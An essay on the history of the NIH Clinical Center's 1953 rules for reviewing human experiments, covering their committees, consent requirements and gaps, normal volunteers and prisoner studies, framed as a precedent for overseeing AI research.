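# Institutional review boards as a precedent for governing AI research: the 1953 NIH Clinical Center model

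## Medical experiments before 1953 and the opening of the NIH research hospital

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, at a research institution or acting for one, that must approve research on people before it starts. American universities, hospitals and other organisations that take federal money for such research have needed a committee's approval since 1966, as the sociologist Laura Stark told Rubenstein (2012) in *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*. The members come from different fields. They read the researcher's plan, weigh its risks and closely examine informed consent, which means that a person agrees to take part knowing what the researchers intend to do and what could go wrong. People concerned with AI look to IRBs because they would like AI research to have a similar check, which has worked for decades in research on people, where someone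 other than the experimenter judges a dangerous experiment beforehand and can stop it.

Later sections use three terms from AI. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model abilities or risks require which precautions. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. An obvious weakness of the comparison with medicine is that most of the people an AI experiment might hurt are nowhere near it, whereas a medical subject is in the room with the experimenter.

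American institutional review boards grew out of an arrangement at one hospital, the Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's main medical research agency, opened the hospital in 1953. Until then, American doctors who experimented on people answered to their own conscience, their profession's codes and, if things went badly, a jury.

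### Conscience, codes and lawsuits

Schneider (2005), in *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History*, gives some of the better-known early examples of how doctors approached the ethics of experimenting on patients. In the 1820s William Beaumont, an army doctor on the northwestern frontier, treated a man whose gunshot wound gave access to his stomach. Beaumont had him sign an indenture promising to assist in any experiments Beaumont chose to make on his stomach, in return for lodging and $150 a year. Schneider calls this "not exactly consent". The French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote in 1865 that a doctor had a duty to experiment on a patient whom the experiment might save, but no right to perform one that could harm the subject, however much science might gain. William Osler, who had made his name at the Johns Hopkins medical school, said in 1907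 that experiments must be done on animals first and that the patient must give full consent.

These opinions were not binding, but Prussia went further and set rules for its clinics. In 1892 a Breslau professor, Albert Neisser, had inoculated four children and three adolescent prostitutes with serum from syphilis patients, without anyone's consent. All seven caught the disease, and in 1900 the Prussian government forbade its clinics to carry out non-therapeutic interventions on minors, or on anyone who had not agreed after a proper explanation. The United States had no comparable rules. According to *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972), no federal or state statute specifically regulated research on human subjects before 1950. The American Medical Association (AMA) had had a code of ethics since the 1840s, but it adopted rules on experiments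 only after the Second World War.

That left malpractice law, the body of court decisions on when an injured patient can collect damages from a doctor. These decisions start in England with Slater v. Baker and Stapleton (1767), which Annas (2012) retells in *Doctors, Patients, and Lawyers*. Slater's broken leg had healed badly. Baker, a surgeon, and Stapleton, an apothecary, broke it again and stretched it in "a heavy steel thing that had teeth". The treatment went poorly, three surgeons testified that nobody should have used the device, and the jury awarded Slater £500. The appeal court upheld the award. It granted that the two men might be as skilful as any in England, but said they had acted "contrary to the known rule and usage of surgeons". The judges also thought it reasonable to tell a patient what is about to happen to him, so the case can serve as authority for two different rules,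 that doctors should not depart from custom and that they should not act without consent.

American courts warned surgeons against departing from established methods. In June 1866, a woman named Carpenter dislocated her elbow when a horse threw her in Dansville, New York. Blake, the local surgeon, set it using an untried method. The joint stiffened and, by her account, the arm became almost useless. She sued and won, and Blake appealed. The New York Supreme Court held in 1871 that surgeons must follow the established system, and that "if they depart from it, they do it at their peril". Ratnoff and Smith (1968), in *Human Laboratory Animals*, call this the physician's peril doctrine. A higher court reversed the judgment a year later on other grounds, but later decisions reinforced the doctrine.

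In 1935 the Michigan Supreme Court took a more favorable view of medical experiments in *Fortner v. Koch*. Koch, a Detroit doctor, had looked at a patient's swollen knee, diagnosed cancer and injected an antitoxin, without the X-ray, blood test and tissue sample that local practice called for. The patient had syphilis, and improved as soon as other doctors treated him for it. Writing for the court, Justice Sharpe (1935) accepted that if medicine is to progress "there must be a certain amount of experimentation carried on". However, he required that the patient, or whoever is responsible for the patient, know and consent, and that the experiment "must not vary too radically from the accepted method of procedure".

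Historians often quote that sentence, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Ratnoff and Smith note that it was dictum, a remark the court did not need in order to decide the case. Koch was at fault because he had skipped the ordinary tests. Most of the other "experiment" cases are similar. In one from 1932, a physician used a radio diagnostic machine he had invented on a nine-year-old girl, concluded that she had meningitis, and so delayed treatment of her actual illness, a bone infection. Ratnoff and Smith think the judges were describing quackery or bad practice and were wrong to call it experiment.

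In 1953, the law addressed doctors who tried an unusual treatment to cure a patient and failed. American courts had not yet ruled on experiments done only to gain knowledge, with no benefit to the subject. Ratnoff and Smith date the first case to touch on such experiments to the 1960s. According to Frankel, none of the earlier decisions prohibited controlled research aimed at new knowledge, but they failed to distinguish it from carelessness. Lawsuits also came only after someone had been hurt and knew whom to blame.

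### The Nuremberg Code

By then, a text written for precisely this kind of research already existed. In December 1946, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg began trying 23 German physicians and officials for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The defence argued, with evidence, that the conventions on human experiments were ambiguous. According to *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (Moreno, 1997), this apparently made a deep impression on the three judges. They convicted fifteen of the defendants and sentenced seven to death. Their judgment of August 1947 also set out ten conditions that any experiment on a human being must meet.

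The first principle is that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". The others deal mostly with risk. Animal experiments must come first, the danger must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and both the subject and the scientist in charge must be able to stop the experiment, with the scientist prepared to do so. Much of the wording came from Andrew Ivy, the expert witness the AMA had sent to the trial. The AMA's House of Delegates had approved a shorter version of Ivy's rules, with nearly the same principles, in December 1946, eight months before the judges issued theirs.

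The Code had no one to apply it. Schneider points to the end of its first condition, which makes each individual who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment responsible for ensuring consent and forbids them to delegate that duty. This was a natural rule for judges who had just tried 23 people for what they had personally done. It also meant that the experimenter remained the only judge of the experiment until something went wrong.

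Most historians think the Code had almost no effect on American medicine in its first years. Moreno gives several reasons. American researchers thought the Nazi doctors were too extreme, and concentration camps too unlike hospitals, for the Code to concern civilised scientists. They also thought the Hippocratic tradition was enough for the profession to police itself. And an absolute rule of voluntary consent would have ruled out research on children, which doctors had long done and considered important. Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist and law professor, summed up the attitude: "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". According to *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), however, the judges did not intend the Code to apply only to the case before them or to exempt ordinary hospital research.

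Another, less damning explanation is that many researchers distinguished between healthy subjects and sick patients. The presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found this when it interviewed leading researchers who had worked in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers had traditionally asked healthy people for consent, a practice that went back at least to Walter Reed's experiments at the turn of the century. With patients, the tradition was to trust the doctor's wisdom and good intentions. Some researchers thought the Code covered only healthy subjects, as the National Academies also note.

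One exception was a metabolic research ward where the sociologist Renée Fox watched physicians at work in the early 1950s. She found them very alert to the ethics of what they were doing, and in her account they worked by something close to the Nuremberg Code. The other exception was the national security establishment, civilian and military. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, embarrassed by wartime injections of plutonium into hospital patients, told a contractor that a patient must give "complete and informed consent in writing". In October 1952 a Pentagon lawyer, Stephen Jackson, persuaded the Armed Forces Medical Policy Council to recommend the whole Nuremberg Code as Defense Department policy, plus a ban on using prisoners of war. But civilian doctors would have had no way to learn from any of this, because the Pentagon debates were secret and even the Atomic Energy Commission's own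 laboratory at Los Alamos had only a vague idea of the Commission's rules in 1951.

Stark became interested in the history of IRBs because of this puzzle. The historians she was reading explained why the Code had so little effect in the United States, but the IRB training required for her own research traced American research ethics directly to it.

### A hospital for experiments

The Clinical Center also grew out of the war. Antibiotics had made it look as though laboratory science could cure almost anything, and Thomas Parran, the Surgeon General and head of the Public Health Service, which included NIH, wanted a research hospital larger than any then in operation. *Beacon of Hope*, NIH's history of the Center, traces his reasons partly to the syphilis drugs of the early 1930s. Doctors had found the right dose only when separate investigators gave the drugs to separate groups of patients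 under one protocol, which required dozens or scores of people for each trial. Congress began to fund construction in 1948. The building had 514 beds (NIH elsewhere gives 540), and the first patient, a 67-year-old farmer named Charles Meredith, arrived for hormone treatment in July 1953.

The Center was for NIH's intramural research, which its own staff conduct, as opposed to the extramural research it funds at other institutions. The layout followed from this purpose, with patient rooms on the south side of a double corridor and laboratories on the north side. Six further wings held laboratories for scientists who did no clinical work. Patients came by referral, at first from Washington doctors and nearby medical schools, because someone in the building was studying their disease.

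In December 1949 the directors of NIH's separate institutes (cancer, heart and so on) agreed that each institute would look after its own patients from admission to discharge, and that the hospital's central management would have little say. They wanted "the effective conduct of experiments", with patient welfare as a controlling factor, and they wanted investigators to be free of administrators. By NIH's own account, scientific freedom was the Clinical Center's hallmark before it had any patients.

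The wards housed patients, who had an illness that called for investigation or treatment, and healthy "normal volunteers", who served as the comparison. In the early years, the volunteers were conscientious objectors to the Korean War from the Brethren and Mennonite churches, who could do their national service by living in the hospital and taking part in experiments, as Stark explained to Rubenstein.

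In 1953, the test in a malpractice case was what other competent doctors did. Edward Rourke, a former government lawyer, told Frankel that the Clinical Center existed to do "nonstandard things", and to do them for new knowledge as well as for treatment. Taken literally, the Dansville rule put its whole staff at legal risk every working day. The Michigan rule was more lenient but did not remove the risk, because consent excused an experiment only if it also stayed fairly close to accepted method, and a hospital whose job was to find new methods could hardly promise that. NIH also admits that Bethesda had no established culture of medical practice to support clinical research when the hospital opened.

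The standard could not be applied to the normal volunteers, because a healthy person has no disease and therefore no accepted treatment to follow or depart from. The volunteers also lacked the usual safeguard of a doctor's loyalty to the patient, and Bernard's principle would have forbidden any experiment on them that carried a risk. Frankel's interviews suggest that NIH officials first recognized the problem with these volunteers. Officials were reluctant to come between a doctor and a patient, but the volunteers were not patients, and someone had to decide how much danger it was right to put them in and how much to tell them.

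NIH also had a more self-interested reason to put rules in writing. Courts relied on the profession's own standards of proper practice, and a conference of researchers and lawyers concluded in 1959 that in a case about research they would look to the methods of reputable institutions. If that was right, a hospital with a careful procedure would be helping to set the standard by which a court might later judge it. The rules that NIH adopted on November 17, 1953 kept the old phrase "accepted medical practice" but added a requirement that any plan departing from it go before colleagues first.

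## The 1953 rules: which experiments went to a committee and who decided

Most experiments at the Clinical Center never had to go before a committee. The policy of November 17, 1953 accompanies NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953), a short charter for the board that drew up the hospital's standards of care. NIH gave principal investigators, the researchers responsible for planning and running studies, "primary responsibility" for the research and for the medical care that went with it. Each institute's director designated its principal investigators. Colleagues had to review a plan beforehand only if it involved an "unestablished, nonstandard or unusually hazardous procedure". NIH called this review group consideration.

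Under the 1953 rules, ordinary projects needed no review, and the panels that reviewed the others could only make recommendations. Some later writers describe the rules as broader than they were. *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* (Homedes and Ugalde, 2025), for example, states that from 1953 NIH required a review panel to approve every intramural clinical project.

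The drafters presented this as advice for investigators who might be unsure whether a plan was acceptable. But they also wrote that a qualifying procedure "shall receive" group consideration before anyone undertook it, which made review compulsory for those procedures. The criteria for qualifying were therefore very important.

### Deviation and hazard

A procedure qualified for committee review if it deviated from accepted medical practice or involved unusual hazard. The two often go together, but a new way of sampling blood may be harmless, and patients sometimes die from standard operations.

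The drafters did not list the procedures they had in mind, noting that doctors adapt every procedure to the patient and that every procedure carries some risk. They wanted each case judged separately, against the "total experience" of institutions whose staff the profession respected. This standard was more permissive than the one in the old malpractice cases, which was the custom of ordinary surgeons. An investigator in Bethesda could compare a plan with the work of the best research hospitals, which presumably tried unusual procedures more often.

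NIH did limit the use of that yardstick. Published reports that another hospital had used the same technique, with no known harm to anyone, did not "of themselves" excuse an investigator from submitting the plan. The drafters gave no reason, but two possible ones are that doctors are more likely to publish their successes and that "no known harm" can mean that nobody followed the patients for long. The reports still counted as evidence, and the investigator had to cite them.

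Hazard had two meanings. The first was danger to the subject's life or "relative state of well-being". The drafters applied this to normal volunteers and to sick people, "whether considered curable or incurable", which rules out the argument that a dying patient has nothing left to lose. The second was danger to the subject's chances of cure or relief because the investigator withheld or delayed an established treatment. An experiment could therefore be hazardous even if the investigator did nothing to the patient, which matters for any study that compares treated patients with untreated ones or takes patients off their medicine to get a clean measurement.

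An investigator with a plan of either kind had to write it up in whatever form the institute's director prescribed. The write-up gave the reasons for the experiment, the relevant laboratory, animal and human research, the experience of the investigator and others, and, "insofar as possible", the potential hazard. Only a qualified physician or dentist could take responsibility for clinical work, and everyone else on the project, even a physiologist who had designed the experiment, worked under that person's authority.

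### The committees and the directors

From there a plan could pass through as many as three bodies on its way to the NIH Director.

| Body | Who set it up | What it reviewed | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute committee | The institute's director | Unusually hazardous projects by the institute's own staff | Recommend approval, changes, disapproval or referral to the Medical Board |
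| Clinical Research Committee | The Medical Board | Deviating or unusually hazardous research that a director referred to it | Investigate, bring in other experts and advise |
| Medical Board | The NIH Director, who named the members | The Clinical Research Committee's recommendations | Pass them to the institute and the NIH Director |

The director of the Clinical Center had to make similar arrangements for projects by the hospital's own staff.

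NIH expected the institute committees to settle most cases without referring them further. Their members were to consider whether the procedure was necessary, whether it was medically and ethically proper, and whether the institute had people or equipment that could make it less dangerous. A committee that recommends safeguards, such as having a second doctor in the room, may do more good than one that only votes yes or no.

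NIH left the make-up of these committees almost entirely to the institutes. It set no minimum size and required no outside members. An institute director did not even need a committee, since the rules allowed a "committee or other mechanism", which on a literal reading might have been one trusted deputy. The 1953 text did not require reviewers to have "no direct involvement or intellectual investment in the research", although a history page from the university Missouri Western describes the arrangement that way, as people like to describe review boards today. An institute's reviewers could be the investigator's close colleagues, with the same boss and an interest in the same disease.

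The Clinical Research Committee was an expert committee under the Medical Board, and it could consult colleagues inside or outside NIH who knew more about a given problem. It could consider only cases referred by the NIH Director, the Clinical Center's director, or an institute or clinical director. A principal investigator who wanted its opinion, perhaps after an unfavorable one from the institute, had to ask the institute director to request it. The policy gave no comparable route to patients or to nurses who were worried about them.

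The Medical Board sat above it and had one representative from each institute, three members from a list those representatives drew up, three from a list by the Clinical Center's director, and the hospital's chief of professional services. The Clinical Center's director also sat on the board and reported its findings to the NIH Director, but was the only member without a vote. The institutes' nominees therefore held most of the votes, which fits the institute directors' 1949 agreement to keep the hospital's management out of their research.

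None of these bodies could approve or forbid an experiment by itself. All the Medical Board's actions were "advisory to the Director", and the Clinical Research Committee's recommendations went through the Board for the Director's "information or advice". According to Frankel, the Director had the final authority. The great majority of cases, however, were supposed to end in the institute, where the committee made its recommendations to the institute director. That director had designated the investigator and set up the committee, and the director's institute would get the credit if the experiment worked. The policy guaranteed that colleagues would consider a qualifying plan before it began, but if they advised against it, only a director could stop it.

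NIH also provided for a small standing committee to handle questions too large for one hospital. It would serve the whole Public Health Service, with members from NIH and the Service's other bureaus. The committee was to write general principles on human research and advise the Surgeon General. Directors could send it unusually important problems, but projects did not routinely go to it for review.

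### What subjects had to know, and when they signed

Under the policy, staff were to consider the subject "a member of the research team". In practice, this meant that every prospective patient received an oral explanation, in terms the patient could understand, of the proposed investigation, the patient's role in it and "any potential danger". General written information, or something similar, supplemented the explanation.

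Consent requirements were stricter for more dangerous or unusual procedures. If a procedure deviated from accepted practice, the doctor had to obtain the patient's voluntary agreement, "based on informed understanding", and the next of kin's where appropriate, and note on the chart what the explanation had covered and any problems the patient had raised. If the procedure involved unusual hazard, the patient first had to sign a statement showing that they understood its purpose and dangers and were willing to take part. Surgery, anaesthesia and photography had their own standard forms, as in other hospitals.

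NIH required a signature, which the Nuremberg judges had not, but only for the greatest risks. The physician in charge was ultimately responsible for informing the patient and obtaining agreement, and no committee member had to meet the patient or read the signed statement. Once in the hospital, patients were to receive information "in keeping with the development of a sound physician-patient relationship". A doctor who thought that bad news would harm a patient could read this as permission to withhold it. Staff were also to follow the rules of conduct of their national professional organisations.

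The historian David Rothman is much more critical, writing in *The Gilded Age of Research* that the Clinical Center set no formal requirements to protect human subjects and no standards for making sure that they were well informed. This is hard to defend as a description of the document, because a rule that nobody may start a hazardous procedure without a signed statement is a formal requirement. It is more plausible as a judgment about discretion, since the doctor decided how much to explain and often whether the hazard was unusual enough to need a signature.

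NIH was stricter about experiments on its own people. Researchers needed the NIH Director's prior written permission to experiment on themselves or on Public Health Service personnel, regardless of the risk. A researcher therefore needed permission to take even a mild drug as an experiment, but might be able to give it to a consenting patient without anyone's approval. The drafters did not explain the rule, but junior employees may find it hard to refuse the head of their laboratory, and scientists with a favourite theory are not always careful with their own bodies.

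### A heart patient and a healthy volunteer

Two invented protocols, or written research plans, show how the rules fit together and where they leak.

Suppose a heart specialist at one of the institutes is treating a 50-year-old man for high blood pressure with a drug that helps somewhat. The specialist wants to stop the drug for three weeks so that it doesn't confuse the results. He would then thread a thin tube through a vein into the man's heart and measure the pressure there before and after a dose of a new compound. Several good hospitals have published reports on the tube that mention no injuries. The compound has so far been given only to dogs.

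This plan should go to review on every ground. There is no accepted medical practice for using the compound, the tube and the compound may both endanger the man's life, and three weeks without his drug may make his illness worse. The published reports on the tube do not excuse the specialist from submitting the plan. The specialist writes up the dog experiments and the likely dangers, and the institute committee discusses them. It might recommend one week without the drug instead of three, and an anaesthetist in the room. The institute director then accepts the advice, rejects it, or sends the plan on to the Clinical Research Committee, which might consult a university cardiologist. The man hears an explanation and signs a statement before the experiment begins.

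Suppose that, instead of the new compound, the specialist plans to use a larger dose of a drug that doctors already prescribe. The specialist reasons that the best hospitals use the tube, that all doctors adjust doses to the patient, and that three weeks without the old drug will do the man little harm because it was not helping him much. All of this could be true, and the drafters had themselves conceded that doctors adjust doses. If the specialist concludes that the plan is within accepted practice and not unusually hazardous, no committee hears of it. The man is sure to receive only the explanation. He signs nothing for the experiment itself, because the signature depends on the same judgment of hazard as the review.

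The rules also left a gap when a specialist admitted that the larger dose was nonstandard but believed it was safe. The policy's general rule required group consideration for any nonstandard procedure, but the institute committees handled only projects with unusual hazard, and the Clinical Research Committee heard about other deviations only if a director referred them. A conscientious institute director would have found someone to review the plan, but a busy one could have let it through and still followed the committee's terms of reference.

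The other protocol uses the same tube and larger dose in a healthy 21-year-old, one of the conscientious objectors who lived in the hospital, for comparison with the heart patient. He has no illness, so he cannot lose a chance of cure, and only the danger to his life and well-being counts. Under the November 1953 text, his case could have escaped review much as the patient's did. The drafters mentioned normal volunteers when they defined hazard but did not automatically send experiments on them to a committee, and the specialist could again have called the tube an established technique.

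NIH soon closed this route. In 1954 it extended independent review and written consent to all its intramural research on normal volunteers, according to the National Academies' *The Regulatory Framework for Protecting Humans in Research*. Frankel writes that every volunteer project went to the Clinical Research Committee, while patient projects went there only if someone referred them. He presents this distinction as part of the 1953 guidelines, but the November text doesn't contain it, and he is probably describing the rules after the change. From then on, any plan involving healthy volunteers went to review without anyone first having to decide whether the tube was unusually dangerous.

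A specialist could still have avoided the committee by choosing a different subject. The hospital had plenty of patients with healthy hearts who were being treated for other conditions, such as a skin disease or a tumour. One of them could have served as the comparison just as well, and the looser rules for patients would have applied. The specialist could also have waited until the experiment was under way to make a riskier change. The 1953 policy dealt with procedures before they began and did not require anyone to report back to a committee. If the specialist wanted to raise the dose in the fourth week, the specialist again had to notice that this might be a new and more hazardous procedure.

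Oddly, from 1954 the healthy man had the stronger protection, although the tube is probably more dangerous for a man with a bad heart. NIH officials' reluctance to interfere between doctor and patient makes sense when the doctor is choosing a treatment, but much less so for the comparison patient, who doesn't benefit from the tube.

### The investigator judges first

Experiments could avoid committee review in all these ways because a committee could weigh a hazard only after someone had judged it unusual. The principal investigator made that judgment first, and then the investigator's own institute did.

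There is a good argument for starting with the investigator, who had read the literature, knew the patient and had perhaps done the procedure many times. A committee might have needed days to learn what the investigator already knew. The hospital would also have produced far more plans than a few senior doctors could read closely. If they had reviewed every plan, they might have given the dangerous ones no more attention than the rest.

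But the investigator also wanted the experiment to happen, and people who do risky things often stop noticing the risk. Submitting a harmless plan wasted only an afternoon of colleagues' time, but if an investigator wrongly held back a dangerous one, the committee never saw it and could not correct the mistake. Directors could refer any case they heard about, but nobody had the job of checking the plans that investigators kept to themselves, and the policy contained no penalty for failing to submit.

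The 1954 rule for normal volunteers is better in this respect because an outsider can check whether it applies. The admission papers would have shown whether a subject was a volunteer or a patient, but not whether a hazard was unusual. However, such a rule covers many trivial experiments and misses every dangerous one on a patient.

James Shannon, who directed NIH from 1955 to 1968, came to think that the part of the system covering patients was failing. He told Frankel that investigators "too frequently" declared a procedure safe in their institutes' protocols because someone had already used it on a patient with a particular disease. The drafters had refused to accept a similar excuse based on published reports. Shannon thought it quite proper to study sick people to learn about their diseases, but the procedures were nonstandard and had not received the careful review they would have received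 for use in a healthy person. He began asking each institute what experimental work its staff were doing on patients, and learned that they were using a good deal of nonstandard diagnosis and treatment.

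## What the committee did in practice, 1953 to 1965

NIH sent every project on normal volunteers to the Clinical Research Committee, but the committee saw projects on patients only if someone referred them. Shannon told Frankel that officials had made "a positive decision" about this because they thought it would be "intrusive for an administrative body to interfere" between doctor and patient.

The reasoning was respectable. All treatment involves some guesswork, and a committee that second-guessed the doctor might do more harm than good.

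But the Clinical Center was an odd place to rely on the doctor's loyalty. Its mandate from Congress barred it from admitting anyone for treatment alone, as Stark explains in *The Imperial Logic of American Bioethics*. Every patient was also a research subject, and the doctor who was supposed to protect the patient from the experiment often ran it.

Shannon had helped create this arrangement. In 1949, when he was scientific director of the Heart Institute, his presentation started the talks in which the institutes took charge of their own patients. According to NIH's history of the hospital, he also persuaded the other institutes to put laboratory heads ahead of administrators.

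### The normal volunteers

Time's *Conscientious Guinea Pigs*, an article from the programme's early years, reported that about 4,000 conscientious objectors a year were choosing civilian work over the army. Most became attendants in mental hospitals, and about a dozen people were living in Bethesda as research subjects. For each subject, the government paid $115 a month to the church that recruited them, and the church passed on $10 to $20 as pocket money. Two of the subjects were women, who were exempt from the draft and had come for a year at their churches' request.

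Stark told Rubenstein that in the mid-1950s NIH got federal policy changed so that it could use any healthy civilian. More church members then came as a form of mission work, and college students followed. By the early 1960s NIH had "procurement contracts" with several colleges, a few labour unions and the national organisations of two churches. Its scientists estimated how many healthy people their studies would need and sent in an order every three months. Thousands of people eventually lived in the hospital, according to University of Chicago Press's announcement of *The Normals*, Stark's history of the programme, due out in January 2027.

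Many of the studies measured how a healthy body handles food and hormones. Wayne Reeve, a 21-year-old Quaker from Indianapolis, spent eight hours with a needle in his wrist while ACTH, a hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands, dripped into his blood. The bottle hung from a stand on wheels so he could visit friends on the ward. Arthur Birk, who had done the same test earlier, then went on a salt-free diet and lost 15 pounds in a week. The two women took small daily doses of cortisone and gave blood so that doctors could measure how fast the cortisone disappeared. They later took hormones tagged with radioactive atoms.

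McNees's *An abnormal reunion* describes the longer ordeal of Jim Conrad, a Mennonite from Oregon, in 1958. He ate the same solid foods every day for several weeks, then had only skim milk and oil: corn oil for nine weeks, coconut oil for six, and fish oil for two. Conrad says the experience helped confirm his decision to become a doctor.

The committee received every volunteer project, so it must have spent a fair amount of its time on studies involving skim milk, but it also had more dangerous plans to consider. New Books Network's *Laura Stark, "Behind Closed Doors"*, a summary of Stark's 2012 book on review boards, mentions volunteers whom researchers dosed with LSD or infected with malaria and influenza. It also mentions that some volunteers escaped from the hospital.

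Accounts of these experiments describe what the volunteers swallowed in far more detail than what the committee thought of it. The committee's recommendations went up through the Medical Board, so the obvious place to look for a decision on a particular study is the Board's minutes, which the National Library of Medicine holds from January 1953. The studies that took place cannot be used to work out how many plans the committee changed or rejected.

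Stark dates the first death of a normal volunteer to 1980, more than 25 years after the programme began, which counts in the arrangement's favour. It is hard to know how much credit the committee deserves, since some studies, such as those of monotonous diets, carried little risk of death, and a count of deaths in the hospital would miss any harm that took decades to appear. Still, NIH gave healthy people malaria in those years, and a long run without a death is better than one might have expected.

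### A student's insulin test

Stark's account of Carolyn Matthews shows how much a committee could miss even in a study it was supposed to see. Matthews came to the Clinical Center in October 1962, aged about 18, after two months of classes at Antioch College in Ohio, where students alternated between study and jobs. NIH gave her a bed, meals and a small stipend, and the college gave her course credit. The institute for arthritis and metabolic diseases put her in a study of how fast the body clears insulin. She had to urinate every fifteen minutes into a commode in the open hospital room while nurses waited. She couldn't do it on schedule, and a nurse noted that the test was "running irregularly".

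By then NIH had required written consent from all normal volunteers for eight years. Matthews's file contains the researchers' log, the nurses' notes and various legal forms, but no consent form. That doesn't prove she never signed one, since a page can easily go missing in half a century. Her recollection is more troubling. She told Stark that the doctors may have thought she understood more than she did, that she was not assertive enough to correct them, and that "it never occurred to me to question anything". She also warned that it was hard to separate what she felt in 1962 from how it looked 54 years later.

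In February 1963 the *Washington Post* printed a photograph of her in a white coat and assured readers in the article that no volunteer ever started a test without first understanding its purpose, methods and discomforts. Stark says that NIH admitted only sympathetic journalists.

Matthews was wearing the coat because she also worked in the hospital, unpaid, grinding up animal thyroid glands for a laboratory. The head of the laboratory, Jan Wolff, supervised the young scientist who had enrolled Matthews in the insulin study, and Matthews babysat for Wolff's family in the evenings. Other volunteers also worked, typing doctors' letters or looking after laboratory animals, according to The Wesleyan Connection's *Stark Finds Treasure Buried Within the Bureaucracies*.

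If NIH restricted experiments on its own staff because employees find it hard to refuse their superiors, then Matthews needed the same protection, but as a volunteer she apparently did not count as staff. The committee would also have had little chance to notice the problem. A research plan would have described the insulin, the urine samples and the number of healthy subjects, but it probably would not have mentioned that one of those subjects was looking after the supervisor's children.

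### Prisoners and a monkey virus

For most of the 1960s the federal Bureau of Prisons flew or bussed 25 men to the Clinical Center every five weeks, or about 260 a year. More than 1,000 prisoners took part in virus studies there. Pesci (2010), in *Stark’s Medical Research Ethics OpEd Published in L.A. Times*, lists pneumonia, influenza, the common cold and simian virus 40 among the infections researchers gave them.

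This last virus comes from monkeys and had contaminated polio vaccine that millions of Americans received between 1954 and 1961. Researchers knew that it caused cancer in animals but not what it did to people, so NIH had a strong reason to find out. *The virus, the prisoners, and the past* (Stark, 2013) recounts that in the early 1960s NIH investigated this partly by studying prisoners on the wards of Vernon Knight, clinical director of the institute for allergy and infectious diseases. The hazard was clearly unusual. If the virus did cause cancer in humans, the men might not have learned of it for years.

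If Frankel is right that all projects on healthy subjects went to the committee, these did too. Stark goes further and argues that the review process enabled NIH to use the prisoners. In her account, the boards' procedures helped keep such experiments out of public view, and their structure made it possible to override scientists and doctors who objected to parts of a study. She had long suspected that NIH used prisoners, but euphemisms in many of the government documents had obscured it.

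"Enabled" may be too strong. American government scientists deliberately infected prisoners in Guatemala with syphilis in the 1940s, before the Clinical Research Committee existed, so NIH might well have run the virus studies without a committee. Stark's argument is more convincing as a claim that the committee protected investigators from criticism. Once respected colleagues had considered a plan and recommended it, the investigator no longer carried the blame alone, and anyone with doubts had already been heard and overruled.

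The prisoner studies also suggest that the committee had problems beyond the patient studies it never saw. A rule sent it every prisoner study, and the experiments went ahead. A committee of research doctors could be expected to ask whether a study was scientifically worthwhile and whether the staff could handle an emergency, but it was less likely to ask whether a man in federal custody was free to say no.

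### The investigator in the room

Many of NIH's doctors had not wanted review. Brian Hunt, who chaired Wheaton College's review board, writes in *Behind Closed Doors, Part 2* (Books & Culture, 2012) that in Stark's history they came into the system "kicking and screaming", and that NIH adopted it out of fear of lawsuits.

The meetings, however, were considerate towards investigators, who attended while their colleagues discussed their plans. *Victims in Our Own Minds?* (Stark, 2007) reports that NIH scientists found any other arrangement unthinkable through the 1960s. They reasoned that nobody knew the methods or the people under study as well as the investigator did.

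Having the investigator at the meeting helps reviewers get facts but makes it harder for them to be candid. A reviewer can ask how long a tube stays in the heart, and the investigator may offer on the spot to shorten the time. But the reviewers worked in the same building as the investigator, many would have had their own plans to put before colleagues, and it is hard to tell a friend in person that an experiment is wrong. The investigator can also explain away each objection as it comes up, while the subject is not there to respond.

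NIH eventually adopted something like the second view. As Stark puts it, people began to see investigators as "contaminants" to sound moral decisions, and NIH phased out their attendance in about 1967. She thinks this was a loss and would like today's boards to talk to investigators before deciding.

While the practice lasted, the committee depended heavily on one person, the investigator, who wrote the plan and answered questions about it. In studies of patients, the investigator was also the first to judge whether the committee needed to hear about the study.

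### Why the committee could not find the gap itself

Shannon kept seeing the same excuse in patient protocols, that someone had already used the procedure on a patient. Each new use strengthened the excuse. Suppose a doctor wants to try a new biopsy needle. He would have to go to the committee before using it on a healthy volunteer, but he tries it on a very sick patient, decides that the hazard is not unusual, and tells no committee. Nobody notices any harm. The next doctor can now write that the needle is safe because a colleague has used it, and the one after that can cite two cases. After a year or two the needle looks established, although only the doctors who wanted to use it have considered whether it should be used.

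If the committee received no dangerous patient studies in a given year, it could not tell from its own papers whether there were none or investigators were keeping them to themselves. More expertise or longer meetings would not have helped. The committee also could not count on the officials who referred cases, because some of them ran research themselves. Knight, for example, could refer patient studies as a clinical director, but he also had wards of his own.

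Shannon found the problem by reading the institutes' own protocols and asking questions. He needed only access to existing documents and enough authority to get answers. The 1953 policy gave the committee neither. It seems that providing both would have taken little effort, since even a yearly review of a few randomly chosen patient protocols might have revealed the pattern.

Shannon had shown that review was missing but not that patients were hurt, so it is harder to say how bad the gap was. His inquiry, as Frankel reports it, did not count patients, list procedures or identify any injuries, and nonstandard treatment can also be good treatment.

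The evidence also comes mostly from memory. Frankel interviewed Shannon in May 1971 and Joseph Murtaugh, the former head of NIH's programme planning office, two months earlier. By then both had spent years working on stricter rules, which gave them a reason to remember the old ones as inadequate. But Shannon was criticising research done while he was in charge, and people do not usually invent faults in work they oversaw.

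The evidence about the volunteers is much better, and most of it comes from Stark. She spent two years at NIH's history office, where she read consent forms, letters and expense reports, some of which had never been formally archived. She also recorded the memories of more than 100 former volunteers. Many gave her letters and keepsakes or released their medical records to her, according to the University of Houston's *Welfare, Work, and Witness* (2015). Matthews came forward after Stark placed a notice in a college alumni magazine, and people who answer such notices may have fonder memories than those who don't. This research contains the least information about the sick patients, whose studies the committee mostly did not see.

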